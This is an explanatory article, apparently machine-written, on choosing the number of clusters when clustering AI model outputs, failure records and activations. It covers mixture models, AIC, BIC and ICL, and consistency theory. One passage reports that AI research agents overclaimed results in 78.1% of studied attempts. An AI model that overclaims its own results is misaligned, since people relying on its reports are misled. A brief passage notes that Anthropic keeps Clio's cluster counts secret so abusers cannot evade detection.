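# Choosing the number of clusters in AI model behaviour and internal states

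## What is clustered, and what the number of clusters means

Cluster analysis sorts observations into groups without labels given beforehand. AI researchers apply it to the text a model writes, its record of successes and failures, and the numbers inside its network, so that a few groups can summarise thousands of records. Nearly every method requires the analyst to choose the number of groups, usually written K. Several values of K often fit the same data about equally well, so the analyst has to know what the number will be used for before any statistical rule can help.

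### Five kinds of data

The simplest thing to cluster is a set of answers to one prompt. A language model picks its words partly at random, so an analyst can ask it 1,000 times whether a city should ban cars from its centre and get 1,000 different answers. These might fall into a few distinct positions or vary gradually from a firm yes to a firm no. To cluster them, the analyst first uses another network to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

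Longer records are easier to handle once someone has scored them against a checklist. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 800 attempts at research tasks (eight models on 100 tasks each) and marks which failure patterns each attempt contains. Overclaiming was an established failure in 78.1% of the attempts and circular validation in 69.0%. The study reports such counts but does not cluster the attempts. An analyst who clustered the 800 rows of marks would be looking for failures that typically occur together.

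When the data are sequences of right and wrong answers, their order also matters. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a series of benchmark tasks within a continuous conversation, and recorded each success as 1 and each failure as 0. They wanted to know whether failures bunch together, as they would if a conversation could go through periods when failure was more likely.

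Other researchers cluster data from inside the network. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position in its input. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted clusters to 100 million activations at a time from the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a small network forty times on addition modulo 113, changing only the random seed. At each saved checkpoint, they computed 14 summary statistics of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their clusters are stages of training, and some runs reached the solution through fewer stages than others.

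### The mixture model and two variants

All of these data can go into some version of a mixture model, which describes the data as a blend of K probability distributions, the components:

p(x) = π₁ f(x | θ₁) + π₂ f(x | θ₂) + … + π_K f(x | θ_K)

Here f is a distribution of a fixed form, often a Gaussian (the bell curve or its many-dimensional version). The parameters θₖ give the position and spread of component k, and the weights πₖ are positive and sum to one. Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, describes an equivalent two-step process, which draws a component at random, with the weights as probabilities, and then draws the observation from that component. The analyst sees only the observation and has to infer the component. *Finite Mixture Models*, the guide to the R clustering package mclust, illustrates this with the lengths of 256 snappers. The histogram has several peaks,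 probably because the fish belong to different age groups, but nobody recorded their ages.

For checklist data the usual choice is the latent class model. Each observation is now a row of answers y₁, …, y_J, and each component, or class, has its own probability for every answer:

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ · P(y₁ | class k) · … · P(y_J | class k)

The product relies on an assumption that *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a survey study of human respondents, calls local independence, which means that within a class, knowing one answer gives no information about another. If overclaiming and circular validation tend to occur together across the 800 attempts, the model can account for this only by having some classes where both are common and others where both are rare.

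A short checklist also limits K, regardless of fit. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) codes AI-written personas on five yes/no items. These allow 32 response patterns, whose proportions sum to one, so the data supply 31 free numbers. A model with K classes needs 5K answer probabilities and K − 1 weights. Five classes therefore need 29 parameters, but six need 35, which is more than the data can determine. The study accordingly compared one to four classes as its main candidates.

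The hidden Markov model (HMM) adapts the mixture to sequences. Its components are called states, and the state at each step depends on the previous state through a table of transition probabilities. With K = 3, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues found states with success rates of 95.0%, 16.2% and 66.0% in Claude's reasoning session. The probabilities of staying in the same state from one task to the next were 0.978, 0.939 and 0.952 respectively, giving average stays of about 45, 16 and 21 tasks. The researchers describe the states as statistical constructs inferred from the outcomes, distinct from any internal state of the language model.

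### Fitting, and why fit cannot settle K

The standard way to fit a mixture is to look for the parameters that maximise the log-likelihood, the log of the probability that the model gives to the data. Direct maximisation is hard because the memberships are unknown. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets round this by alternating between memberships and parameters:

1. Start from a guess at the parameters or at the memberships.
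2. For each observation, compute the probability that it came from each component, given the current parameters (the E-step).
3. Re-estimate each component's parameters from all the observations, weighted by those probabilities (the M-step).
4. Repeat the E-step and the M-step until the log-likelihood stops rising.

Each round of EM raises the log-likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum that depends on the starting guess. Analysts therefore run it from many starting points and keep the result with the highest log-likelihood.

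K-means, probably the best-known clustering method, is a limiting case of the Gaussian mixture model. It assumes that all components are spherical Gaussians of the same size and weight, and that this common size shrinks towards zero. The membership probabilities then go to 0 or 1, and fitting the model reduces to assigning each point to the nearest centre, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating. For embeddings with 768 entries, an unrestricted Gaussian component has about 296,000 parameters, while a k-means cluster has only the 768 coordinates of its centre. However, these restrictions mean that k-means works best on round clusters of similar size.

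It would be convenient to fit several values of K and keep the one with the highest log-likelihood. This fails for a reason that follows directly from the formula. Take the best fit with K components and add one more with weight zero, or copy an existing component and divide its weight between the two copies. As Green notes, the density is unchanged. Every fit available with K components is therefore also available with K + 1, and the best attainable log-likelihood can stay level or rise but never fall. In practice it nearly always rises, because the extra component can bend towards accidents of the sample. (If a software run reports a drop, EM has stopped at a local peak. With Gaussians of unequal spread there is a further trap, since a component can shrink onto a single point and send the likelihood to infinity, so analysts often constrain the spread.)

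Adding states can worsen a model's fit to new data. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues held out the last 30% of Claude's coding session and scored their models on it. The log score was −21.5 with one state and −23.1 with two. Any workable rule for K has to use something besides fit to the data at hand, either held-out data or a penalty for complexity.

### Three aims

How much complexity a model should have depends on its purpose. An analyst who wants only to predict new data needs a good estimate of the overall density, whether or not the components mean anything. For Claude's reasoning session, the held-out log score was −72.427 with one state, −72.228 with two, −72.215 with three and −72.212 with four. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues chose three as a compromise between prediction and complexity, and warned against treating it as the true number of states. Going from two states to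 three raised the probability of the test sequence by only about 1%, so two would have worked almost as well for prediction alone.

Clustering can also be used to summarise data for a reader, in which case the number of clusters should depend partly on how much detail the reader will tolerate. Hu and colleagues chose their number of training stages with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises parameters comparatively heavily, because they wanted simpler and more interpretable models. That is a sensible reason if the goal is a readable diagram, but it has no bearing on how many stages training really has.

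The most demanding aim is to claim that distinct kinds exist, which is also one of the oldest uses of mixture models. In 1893 the biologist Walter Weldon noticed that a histogram of body proportions in female shore crabs was lopsided, and speculated that the population was splitting in two. Karl Pearson fitted two Gaussians to the measurements the following year. But a good fit with two components is weak evidence for two kinds of crab, because a single kind with a lopsided distribution would produce it too. Support has to come from evidence the fit did not use. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) fits hidden states to the weights of models trained on successive slices of a data stream. In one such check, the models generalised better to periods in the same state than to periods across a boundary.

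Green warns that once software has assigned every observation to a group, it is easy to discuss the groups as real whatever the analyst's aim, even if the mixture was chosen only as a convenient way to draw a flexible curve.

### Components and clusters

The crab example illustrates a general problem. A component is one term in the mixture formula, whereas a cluster is a group of observations that stands apart from the rest. Components and clusters match when each cluster has the shape of a single component, but real clusters often have other shapes.

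Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, show this with a standard set of enzyme measurements. With three Gaussians, one component covered the low values, with a mean of 0.19 and 61% of the weight. With four, under prior assumptions that favour overlapping components, that component split into two, with means of 0.16 and 0.26 and weights of 38% and 23%. The overall curve hardly changed. The new means are less than two of the narrower component's standard deviations apart, and Gaussians that close together always add up to a single hump. The low values therefore still formed one group, but its right tail was longer than a single Gaussian allows, so fitting it took two.

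The same thing happened with 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which form two obvious clusters by duration and waiting time. BIC was slightly better with three components than with two, and Celeux and colleagues interpreted the third component as a correction to the shape of one cluster. The integrated completed likelihood, a related score that also penalises uncertain cluster membership, was clearly better with two.

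Shafran and colleagues modelled activations with K set to 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components. They took 670 components from the models with K = 8,000 and used a language model to judge whether each one shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. For 61% at least one neighbour did, and for 20% all three did. For example, happiness and surprise had separate components within a wider group about emotions. The figure of 8,000 is therefore the number of pieces in the approximation, and it shouldn't be reported as the number of concepts.

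### Is K estimated or chosen?

Statisticians disagree about whether an analyst can estimate K, the number of clusters, as they would a mean or a proportion, or can only choose it.

The first argument for "choosing" is that a number of clusters is too large only if the extra clusters do some harm, and that depends on the use. A support team may want customers' messages in five queues while a product team wants fifty topics, and neither has made a mistake about the messages. The data alone don't rule out giving every message its own cluster. When groups overlap without separate peaks, their number also depends on the shape the analyst assumes for each, and the data may provide little evidence about that shape. Large numbers of clusters are open to a more general doubt, because a handful of sharply distinct types is believable, but dozens tend to blur into a continuum, and a count is the wrong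 way to describe a continuum.

The opposing case is that a correctly specified mixture has a true K. Celeux and colleagues define it as the smallest number of components that reproduces the distribution, with all components distinct and all weights positive. This definition rules out the empty and duplicate components that made the likelihood useless for choosing K. The case is stronger for Gaussian components, as Green cites a 1963 proof that a finite mixture of them can be decomposed in only one way. Under certain conditions, BIC will then select the true K once the sample is large enough. In a simulation where the researcher generates the data from four components, the true K is four.

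The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the model being correctly specified. If the assumed shape is wrong, the K that best reproduces the distribution may be far from the number of groups, and more data can widen the gap. Celeux and colleagues themselves call the number of components "a poorly defined quantity", partly because a finite sample may contain no observations from some component. They prefer to infer the number of clusters present in the data, but that number can also be uncertain. When they fitted the enzyme data with a method that starts with ten components and empties the superfluous ones, three clusters had a probability of 57%, and two and four had 19% each.

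Anyone who claims to "estimate" the number of clusters in AI data needs to justify that word. Someone who has collected answers or activations from a language model usually has no independent reason to think that they form Gaussian clusters, whereas an analyst who built the data knows the shape of its components. Without such a reason, it is more accurate to say that the number of clusters was "chosen".

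### Clio, where K is a setting

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) openly treat the number of clusters, K, as a choice in Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models. A language model summarises each conversation, a second network turns the summary into an embedding, and k-means groups the embeddings into K clusters. Another language model then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy.

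In Clio, K depends on the size of the dataset and can run to many thousands. The paper mentions no information criterion for setting K, and it explains that k-means works well for finding neighbourhoods in what is "fundamentally a continuous manifold of conversation types". Its cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, so 100,000 conversations yield 1,000 base clusters, which Clio groups into 100 broader ones and then into 10. While building the hierarchy, Clio handles clusters in batches of about 40, because the full list of names and descriptions might not fit into the language model's input.

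Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, and it recovered the right high-level category 94% of the time. This is good evidence that an analyst can trust the broad categories, but it gives no reason to prefer 1,000 base clusters to 2,000. The number of base clusters still matters because Anthropic also uses Clio to look for coordinated abuse. With too few clusters, a small campaign would be grouped with a larger number of innocent conversations and missed. Tamkin and colleagues therefore keep the exact values of K secret, since an attacker who knew them could work out how much activity would probably go unnoticed.

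## How information criteria choose a number

An information criterion scores each candidate K by how well the model fits and how many parameters it needs. The analyst fits the model with K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, computes the score each time and keeps the K with the lowest. The common criteria share one form:

score = −2ℓ + c · p

Here ℓ is the model's maximum log-likelihood on the data, p is its number of free parameters, and c is the penalty per parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) sets c = 2. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets c = ln n, where n is the number of observations, so it penalizes each parameter more than AIC does once n reaches 8. Some software, including mclust, reverses the sign, so the highest score is best. The penalties differ because AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data, while BIC estimates how probable the data are under the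 model before its parameters are fitted.

### AIC and fit to new data

Suppose the data come from an unknown distribution q, and maximum likelihood gives the parameter estimates θ̂. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the fitted distribution is from q:

D = E[log q(z)] − E[log p(z | θ̂)]

Both averages run over new observations z drawn from q. Since log q(z) is the same whatever K is, the model with the smallest D is the one with the highest average log-likelihood on new observations, as *Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) explains. Nobody can compute that average without knowing q. The log-likelihood of the sample is an obvious substitute, but it is too optimistic, because the same sample determined the parameters. AIC corrects for the optimism in three steps, where θ₀ stands for the true parameters:

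1. On the sample at hand, θ̂ fits better than θ₀, because θ̂ maximises the likelihood there. Near its peak the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, and twice the difference in height follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. The average advantage is therefore p/2.
2. On a new sample of the same size, θ̂ fits worse than θ₀, because it carries the estimation error of the old sample. The curvature and the typical error are the same as before, so the average shortfall is also p/2.
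3. The sample log-likelihood therefore overstates the log-likelihood of new data by about p. Subtracting p and multiplying by −2 gives AIC = −2ℓ + 2p.

The lecture notes *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) derive the penalty from the same two biases of p/2. A model with eleven more parameters therefore has to raise the log-likelihood by more than eleven nats to score better on AIC.

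The argument needs several regularity conditions, most of which *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (2023) lists. Different parameter values must give different distributions, and the true values can't lie on the edge of the allowed range. The log-likelihood must have three continuous derivatives with suitable bounds, and its curvature at the peak must not vanish in any direction. A mixture with a surplus component breaks the first condition, so the correction of p is least reliable in the comparison that decides K.

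AIC also assumes that q belongs to the fitted family. Without that assumption, the correction is the trace of J⁻¹I, where J is the average curvature of the log-likelihood and I is the variance of its slope. When the model is correct, the two matrices are equal and the trace is p. Takeuchi's information criterion estimates the trace from the data, but few analysts use it for mixtures. For sequences, *Asymptotic Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for General Hidden Markov Models* (2018) derives the usual AIC formula, again assuming that the model is correct.

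### BIC and the marginal likelihood

A Bayesian analyst gives the parameters of each model a prior distribution, then asks how probable the data are on average over that prior. This average is the marginal likelihood:

p(y | K) = ∫ p(y | θ, K) p(θ | K) dθ

It already contains a penalty for complexity. A model with many parameters spreads its prior over many possible datasets, so it gives less probability to the one that actually occurred. The integral is hard to compute for a mixture, and BIC replaces it with a large-sample approximation:

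1. When n is large, nearly all of the integral comes from a small region around θ̂. There the log-likelihood is approximately ℓ − (n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀJ(θ − θ̂), where J is now the curvature per observation at θ̂.
2. The prior hardly changes across so small a region, so its value at θ̂ can stand in for all of it. What remains is the integral of a Gaussian curve, which equals (2π/n)^(p/2) · |J|^(−1/2).
3. Taking logs gives ln p(y | K) ≈ ℓ − (p/2) ln n + (p/2) ln 2π − ½ ln |J| + ln p(θ̂ | K).
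4. The last three terms stay roughly constant as n grows. Dropping them and multiplying by −2 gives BIC = −2ℓ + p ln n.

The data narrow each parameter down to a range about 1/√n wide, so only about that fraction of its prior range fits well. This gives a penalty of ½ ln n nats per parameter, which the factor of 2 doubles to ln n.

The dropped terms leave an error that doesn't vanish with more data. The error is small for a particular prior that carries as much information as a single observation. With that prior, the difference in BIC between two models approximates twice the log of their Bayes factor, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. On the scale that mclust reproduces, a difference below 2 is hardly worth mentioning and one above 10 is very strong evidence.

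Like AIC, the approximation requires a single peak away from the edges, with an invertible J, and few parameters relative to n. It also needs a prior that is smooth and positive at the peak. Celeux and colleagues point out that most mixtures don't meet the requirement that parameters be identifiable, so the case for using BIC on them rests on separate theorems.

### Description length and the adjusted penalties

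The minimum description length principle gives BIC's penalty without assuming a prior or a true distribution. It selects the model that allows the shortest coded message from which a receiver could reconstruct the data. The message contains the parameters, followed by the data encoded using them. An ideal code takes −ℓ nats for the data. The data determine each parameter only to within about 1/√n, and encoding a parameter to that precision takes about ½ ln n nats. The total is −ℓ + (p/2) ln n, which is half of BIC, so this basic version always picks the same K as BIC. More refined codes replace the second term with an exact measure of the model's flexibility and can disagree with BIC.

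Sample-size-adjusted BIC sets c = ln((n + 2)/24). *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection* (Chen and Cummings, 2023) traces this formula to work on autoregressive time series, so its constants have no special justification for latent classes. With 1,000 observations, the penalty per parameter is 3.73, compared with 2 under AIC and 6.91 under BIC. Below about 175 observations, the penalty is smaller than AIC's. Because its penalty is always smaller than BIC's, the adjusted version is more likely to find small classes, but also more likely to find false ones.

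Two other variants are AIC3, with c = 3, and consistent AIC, with c = ln n + 1. AIC3 does well at choosing the number of classes for categorical data, though Celeux and colleagues call the reasons largely mysterious.

### ICL and clear assignments

AIC and BIC judge only the overall distribution. Two heavily overlapping components can improve both scores even if nobody could say which observation belongs to which. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) starts from the marginal likelihood of the data and the class labels together. The labels are unknown, so the method fills them in from the fitted model and then applies the same approximation as BIC. In the form used here, the result is

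ICL = BIC + 2E, where E = −Σᵢ Σₖ τᵢₖ ln τᵢₖ

and τᵢₖ is the probability that observation i belongs to class k. The quantity E is the assignment entropy. An observation split evenly between two classes adds 0.69 nats to it, and one split 99 to 1 adds 0.06. ICL therefore rewards classes that stand apart. It doesn't try to recover the true number of components, and Celeux and colleagues warn that it can choose too few when the true components overlap.

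Programs compute the extra term in ICL differently, so ICL values from different programs may not be comparable. For each observation, mclust counts only −ln τ for the assigned class. If an observation's class probabilities are split 90–10, this gives 0.11 nats, whereas the full entropy is 0.33 nats.

### Counting parameters

Every penalty depends on p, the number of values that the fit can set freely. In an example from *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information* (Ohl, Mattei and Precioso, 2025), two Gaussians in one dimension have two means, two variances and one free weight, so p = 5.

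A latent class model with K classes and J yes/no items has KJ + K − 1 parameters, counted the same way as for the five-item personas. With ten items this is 11K − 1, or 10, 21, 32 and 43 parameters for one to four classes. An item with m possible answers needs m − 1 probabilities per class instead of one.

For Gaussian mixtures in d dimensions, the weights and means take K − 1 + Kd parameters. The rest depends on what the analyst assumes about the shape of the components. mclust offers fourteen sets of restrictions, and five of them show the range:

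| Shape of the components | Covariance parameters | Total for d = 10, K = 3 | Cost of one more component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical, same size | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| Spherical, different sizes | K | 35 | 12 |
| Aligned with the axes, otherwise free | Kd | 62 | 21 |
| Any ellipsoid, the same for all | d(d + 1)/2 | 87 | 11 |
| Any ellipsoid, different for each | Kd(d + 1)/2 | 197 | 66 |

The last column matters most for K. With 1,000 observations, adding a shared-shape component improves BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least 38 nats, compared with 228 for an unrestricted component. An analyst who allows unrestricted shapes will therefore often get fewer components, each covering more of the data. mclust chooses the combination of shape and number of components with the best BIC.

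A hidden Markov model (HMM) with K states has K(K − 1) free transition probabilities, K − 1 free starting probabilities and the parameters of each state's output. If the output is only success or failure, the total is K² + K − 1, so a three-state model of an AI system's successes and failures has 11 parameters and a four-state model has 19. Each new state adds more parameters than the one before. Conventions for counting parameters vary here too. Chen and Cummings left out the starting probabilities and counted K² + 18K parameters for sequences with 20 possible actions.

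### A worked example

In an invented example, an analyst has 1,000 independent transcripts from a language model, each scored for the presence of ten behaviours, and fits latent class models with one to four classes. The BIC penalty is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.908 per parameter. The three-class model has 32 parameters and a negative log-likelihood of 5,850, so its BIC is 2 × 5,850 + 32 × 6.908 = 11,921.0. Its classification entropy is 60, so its ICL is higher than its BIC by 2 × 60.

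| K | Log-likelihood | Parameters | Assignment entropy | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6,200 | 10 | 0 | 12,420 | 12,469.1 | 12,469.1 |
| 2 | −5,900 | 21 | 20 | 11,842 | 11,945.1 | **11,985.1** |
| 3 | −5,850 | 32 | 60 | 11,764 | **11,921.0** | 12,041.0 |
| 4 | −5,835 | 43 | 150 | **11,756** | 11,967.0 | 12,267.0 |

AIC selects four classes, BIC three and ICL two. The second class raises the log-likelihood by 300 nats, the third by 50 and the fourth by 15. Each class adds 11 parameters, so AIC improves only if the gain exceeds 11 nats, which it does for all three additions. BIC improves only if the gain exceeds 38 nats, which rules out the fourth class.

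ICL has the same threshold of 38 nats, but it first subtracts the rise in entropy. The third class gains 50 nats of fit and adds 40 nats of entropy, which leaves 10, below the threshold. Entropy would rise by the same amount if about 58 transcripts went from a certain assignment to an even split between two classes. The third class captures a real pattern in the scores, but it blurs the boundaries between groups.

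Adjusted BIC is also lowest at three classes, with 11,819.4 against 11,830.5 for four. AIC3 is lowest at three by only 3 points, so a small change in the data could move the minimum to four.

An analyst who wants to forecast which behaviours will occur together in the next batch has reason to follow AIC. Someone who has to send each transcript to one of several specialist reviewers would do better with ICL's two classes. BIC is 24 points better for three classes than for two, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 160,000. That factor compares only models that assume behaviours are independent within a class, so it isn't evidence that the assumption holds.

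### When BIC finds the true K

BIC's claim to find the true number of components, K₀, rests on large-sample theorems for correctly specified mixtures.

Avoiding too few components is relatively easy. Compared with the true model, a model with fewer than K₀ components loses a fixed average amount of log-likelihood per observation, so its total loss grows in proportion to n. BIC's penalty grows only with ln n, and AIC's stays constant. Brian Leroux proved in 1992 that under mild conditions neither criterion will choose too few components once the sample is large enough.

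Choosing too many components is harder to rule out. In 2000 Christine Keribin proved that, under certain conditions, the gain in fit from components beyond K₀ stays bounded as n grows. BIC's penalty for an extra component grows without limit and eventually exceeds this gain. AIC's penalty stays fixed, so the gain will exceed it in some samples however large n is. The probability that BIC selects K₀ therefore tends to one, a property called consistency, which AIC lacks.

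Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models*, set out Keribin's conditions. The main ones are:

- The observations are independent and come from a mixture in the fitted family, with K₀ no larger than a maximum fixed in advance.
- The parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, they identify the mixture, and the log-density has a bound with a finite average.
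- The component density has derivatives up to the fifth order, with tight bounds on several of them.
- The first and second derivatives of the density are linearly independent.

The last condition fails for Gaussian mixtures with free variances. The derivative of a Gaussian density with respect to the variance is exactly half its second derivative with respect to the mean, so the two are linearly dependent. *Estimation and Model Selection for Model-Based Clustering with the Conditional Classification Likelihood* (2012) describes the Gaussian case that Keribin's proof does cover, in which all components are spherical with the same variance, that variance has a lower bound, and the means lie in a bounded region.

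*Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (Hao and Kasahara, 2025) extends the result to data with at least two measurements per unit, where the dependence between derivatives does not cause the same problem. It proves that BIC is consistent for such data and AIC is not. *Consistent order estimation and minimal penalties* (2010) removes the need for a preset maximum number of components in some settings, if the penalty grows faster than ln ln n and more slowly than n.

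Nguyen and Nguyen removed the need for derivatives by making the penalty slightly larger. One of their versions multiplies BIC's penalty by a factor that equals 1 until n reaches about 3.8 million. On nearly any dataset of behavioural records it would be identical to BIC, yet it comes with a guarantee under much weaker conditions. They take this as reassurance about ordinary BIC. It also shows that a theorem about infinite samples can settle little about a sample of 1,000, since two criteria can be identical at practical sample sizes and still have different guarantees. Nguyen and Nguyen also proved that there is no smallest penalty that meets their conditions, so consistency alone can't single out ln n as the right penalty.

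Consistent criteria also predict less well in the worst case. Nguyen and Nguyen considered data from either one Gaussian or two, all with variance 1. A criterion like AIC, with a large enough constant, keeps the worst-case error of the estimated density proportional to 1/n, the best possible rate. Any consistent criterion does worse by a factor that grows without limit, and for BIC that factor is at least of order ln n. This happens when two components are so close that the data barely separate them. BIC then selects one component and misses a small but real feature of the distribution. No criterion can be both consistent and optimal for prediction in this sense, so a better penalty could not resolve the disagreement between AIC and BIC.

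If the data come from outside the fitted family, there may be no K₀ to find. In that case, Nguyen and Nguyen show that AIC and BIC will eventually choose a K whose best fit is as close to the truth as any candidate's, but not that it will be the smallest such K.

### Simulations with a known answer

Statisticians check how criteria behave at realistic sample sizes by generating data from a known number of components and counting how often each criterion chooses that number. Nguyen and Nguyen drew 200 samples for each combination of mixture and sample size. The two-component mixtures had centres at 0 and 2, and the criteria could choose up to three components. The three-component mixture had centres at −3, 0 and 3, and the criteria could choose up to five. Each percentage is the share of samples in which the criterion chose the true number.

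| True mixture | Criterion | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Laplace components | AIC | 63.0% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| | BIC | 49.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Three Laplace components | AIC | 55.0% | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| | BIC | 23.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two Student t components | AIC | 57.5% | 80.0% | 89.0% |
| | BIC | 75.5% | 100% | 100% |

(A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak, and a Student t distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian.) At n = 100, BIC mostly erred by choosing too few components, and for the three-component mixture it chose a single component in half the samples. From n = 1,000, AIC's errors all came from choosing too many. The low maximum for K makes AIC look better in the two-component designs, where it could choose at most one component too many. The fitted components also had the correct shape in every case, which an analyst of real transcripts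 can't count on.

Psychologists use latent class models heavily and have run many similar studies. The most influential, *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis* (Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén, 2007), simulated samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 from several kinds of mixture, including one with eight items and four classes of equal size. BIC did best among the information criteria. A bootstrap likelihood-ratio test, which compares the improvement in fit from adding a class with the improvement in data simulated without that class, was very consistent across the models.

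Later studies qualify the preference for BIC. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* reports simulations showing that BIC tends to choose too few classes with fewer than about 300 observations, where AIC may do better. The review advises reporting both for such samples. *Mixed Mode Latent Class Analysis* tested models that combine yes/no items with continuous ones. Adjusted BIC chose the correct number of classes most often overall, while BIC did best when most items were continuous or when there were no rare classes. This is consistent with BIC's larger penalty, which the small gain in total log-likelihood from a rare class may not offset. BIC's tendency to choose fewer classes is therefore a drawback for someone looking for an uncommon failure in a few hundred transcripts.

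### When the criteria conflict

Chen and Cummings studied what people do when the scores disagree. They trained HMMs with 2 to 20 states on sequences of player actions from the strategy game StarCraft II, using 30, 490 and 2,980 recorded games. With 30 games, AIC chose nine states, AIC3 six, adjusted BIC four and BIC two. With 490 games, AIC chose 19 and BIC seven, although BIC's score for five states was only 0.4 points worse. With 2,980 games, AIC chose 20, the maximum tested, and BIC chose 14. The published BIC scores imply that n was the number of actions, about 5,100 in the smallest dataset. If n had been the number of games, 30, BIC would have chosen six states for that dataset instead of two.

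The researchers then showed these results to 33 people with some experience of machine learning, mostly students, along with three summaries of how well each model predicted held-out games. Each person picked one model per dataset. For the middle dataset, the seven-state model scored best on two of the three summaries, and 31 people chose it. For the other two datasets, a different model scored best on each summary, and participants' choices varied. Thirteen people chose the two-state model for the smallest dataset, some because it was the simplest, while another participant rejected it because "explaining everything with just two variables sounds dangerous".

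Chen and Cummings grouped the 33 participants by running k-means on their scores with K set to 3. They classed 13 participants as inconsistent, because the weight these participants gave to the criteria relative to the held-out results changed from one dataset to the next. That label is somewhat harsh, since the datasets differed a hundredfold in size and there are good reasons to weigh the evidence differently in small samples. ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Google Bard did not settle on one number either. Asked three times each about the smallest dataset, they chose two states four times, six states four times and four states once.

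Ten participants said they wanted more context. The survey did not describe what the sequences recorded or what the model was for, so they had no purpose to guide how they traded off simplicity and fit. People who knew the purpose might have disagreed less.

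## Why surplus components break the standard theory

AIC and BIC both rely on the condition that different parameter values give different distributions, and surplus components break this condition. Choosing K always involves a model with surplus components, because the analyst has to compare the right number of components with at least one larger number.

### Many parameter values for one distribution

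Take data from a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a mixture that allows a second component with mean b and weight a:

(1 − a) · N(0, 1) + a · N(b, 1)

The empty component corresponds here to a = 0 and the duplicate component to b = 0. When either parameter is zero, the other can take any value. The correct parameter values therefore form two crossing lines in the (a, b) plane, whereas a regular model would have a single point.

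In larger models, the set of parameter values that reproduce the true distribution has more dimensions. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, count these dimensions for latent class models. With ten yes/no items, a surplus class of zero weight leaves its ten answer probabilities free to take any value, while a duplicated class leaves only the division of weight between the two copies free. An analyst who interprets the answer profile of a nearly empty class may therefore be reading numbers that the data hardly determine.

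The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the log-likelihood responds, on average, to small changes in the parameters. Where a = 0, changing b has no effect, so b's row of the matrix contains only zeros and the matrix has no inverse. Statisticians call such a model singular. The derivations of AIC and BIC both assume that the log-likelihood curves downward in every direction near its peak, but in a singular model it can stay flat in some directions.

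The classical likelihood-ratio test of K against K + 1 components fails for the same reason. In a regular model with two unnecessary parameters, the test statistic, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. In the mixture, the true weight a = 0 lies on the edge of its range and b has no true value, so the fit can use whichever value of b best matches the random variation in the sample. Drton and Plummer cite proofs that, for Gaussian components with unrestricted means, the gain grows like ln ln n. This growth is extremely slow (ln ln n is 1.9 at n = 1,000 and 2.6 at a million) but unbounded, so no fixed threshold keeps the error rate constant as n grows. Bounding the means stops the growth, which helps explain why Keribin's consistency theorem requires bounded means, but the statistic still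 does not follow the chi-squared distribution.

### Unbounded likelihoods and local peaks

A practical problem often accompanies surplus components but has a different cause. As mentioned earlier, a Gaussian component can shrink onto a single observation, which sends the likelihood to infinity. AIC and BIC are calculated from the maximum likelihood, which then does not exist, so the mclust package sets a minimum variance. The problem is especially likely when clustering language-model answers, because identical answers have identical embeddings and a component can shrink onto the whole set of duplicates.

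Local peaks distort the choice of K in the other direction. If EM finds the best fit with three components but misses the best fit with four, the four-component model scores too poorly. For a well-known galaxy dataset, Drton and Plummer ran EM from 5,000 random starts for each K. More starts and a minimum variance make the maximum likelihood reliable, but they don't remove the singularity. The mixture above has fixed variances, but its correct parameter values still form two lines.

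### Clone states in switching systems

Surplus states in a sequence model can also distort quantities that researchers want to interpret. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for switching dynamical systems, which are sequence models in which each hidden state, or regime, has its own linear rule for how the observed vector moves from one step to the next. The researchers fit these models to activations from reasoning traces and measure persistence, the probability that the regime stays the same at the next step.

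Their theorem starts from a system with the true number of regimes and replaces one regime with two or more clones that follow the same rule. The system enters the clones in fixed proportions and leaves them with the original regime's probabilities. The probability of moving to any clone, including the current one, equals the original probability of staying. The observed data then have exactly the same distribution as before. But a move between clones now counts as a change of regime, so persistence falls by

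π · s · (1 − δ)

Here π is the share of time the system spent in the original regime, s is the probability of staying in that regime, and δ is the average probability of staying in the same clone, given that the system stays among the clones.

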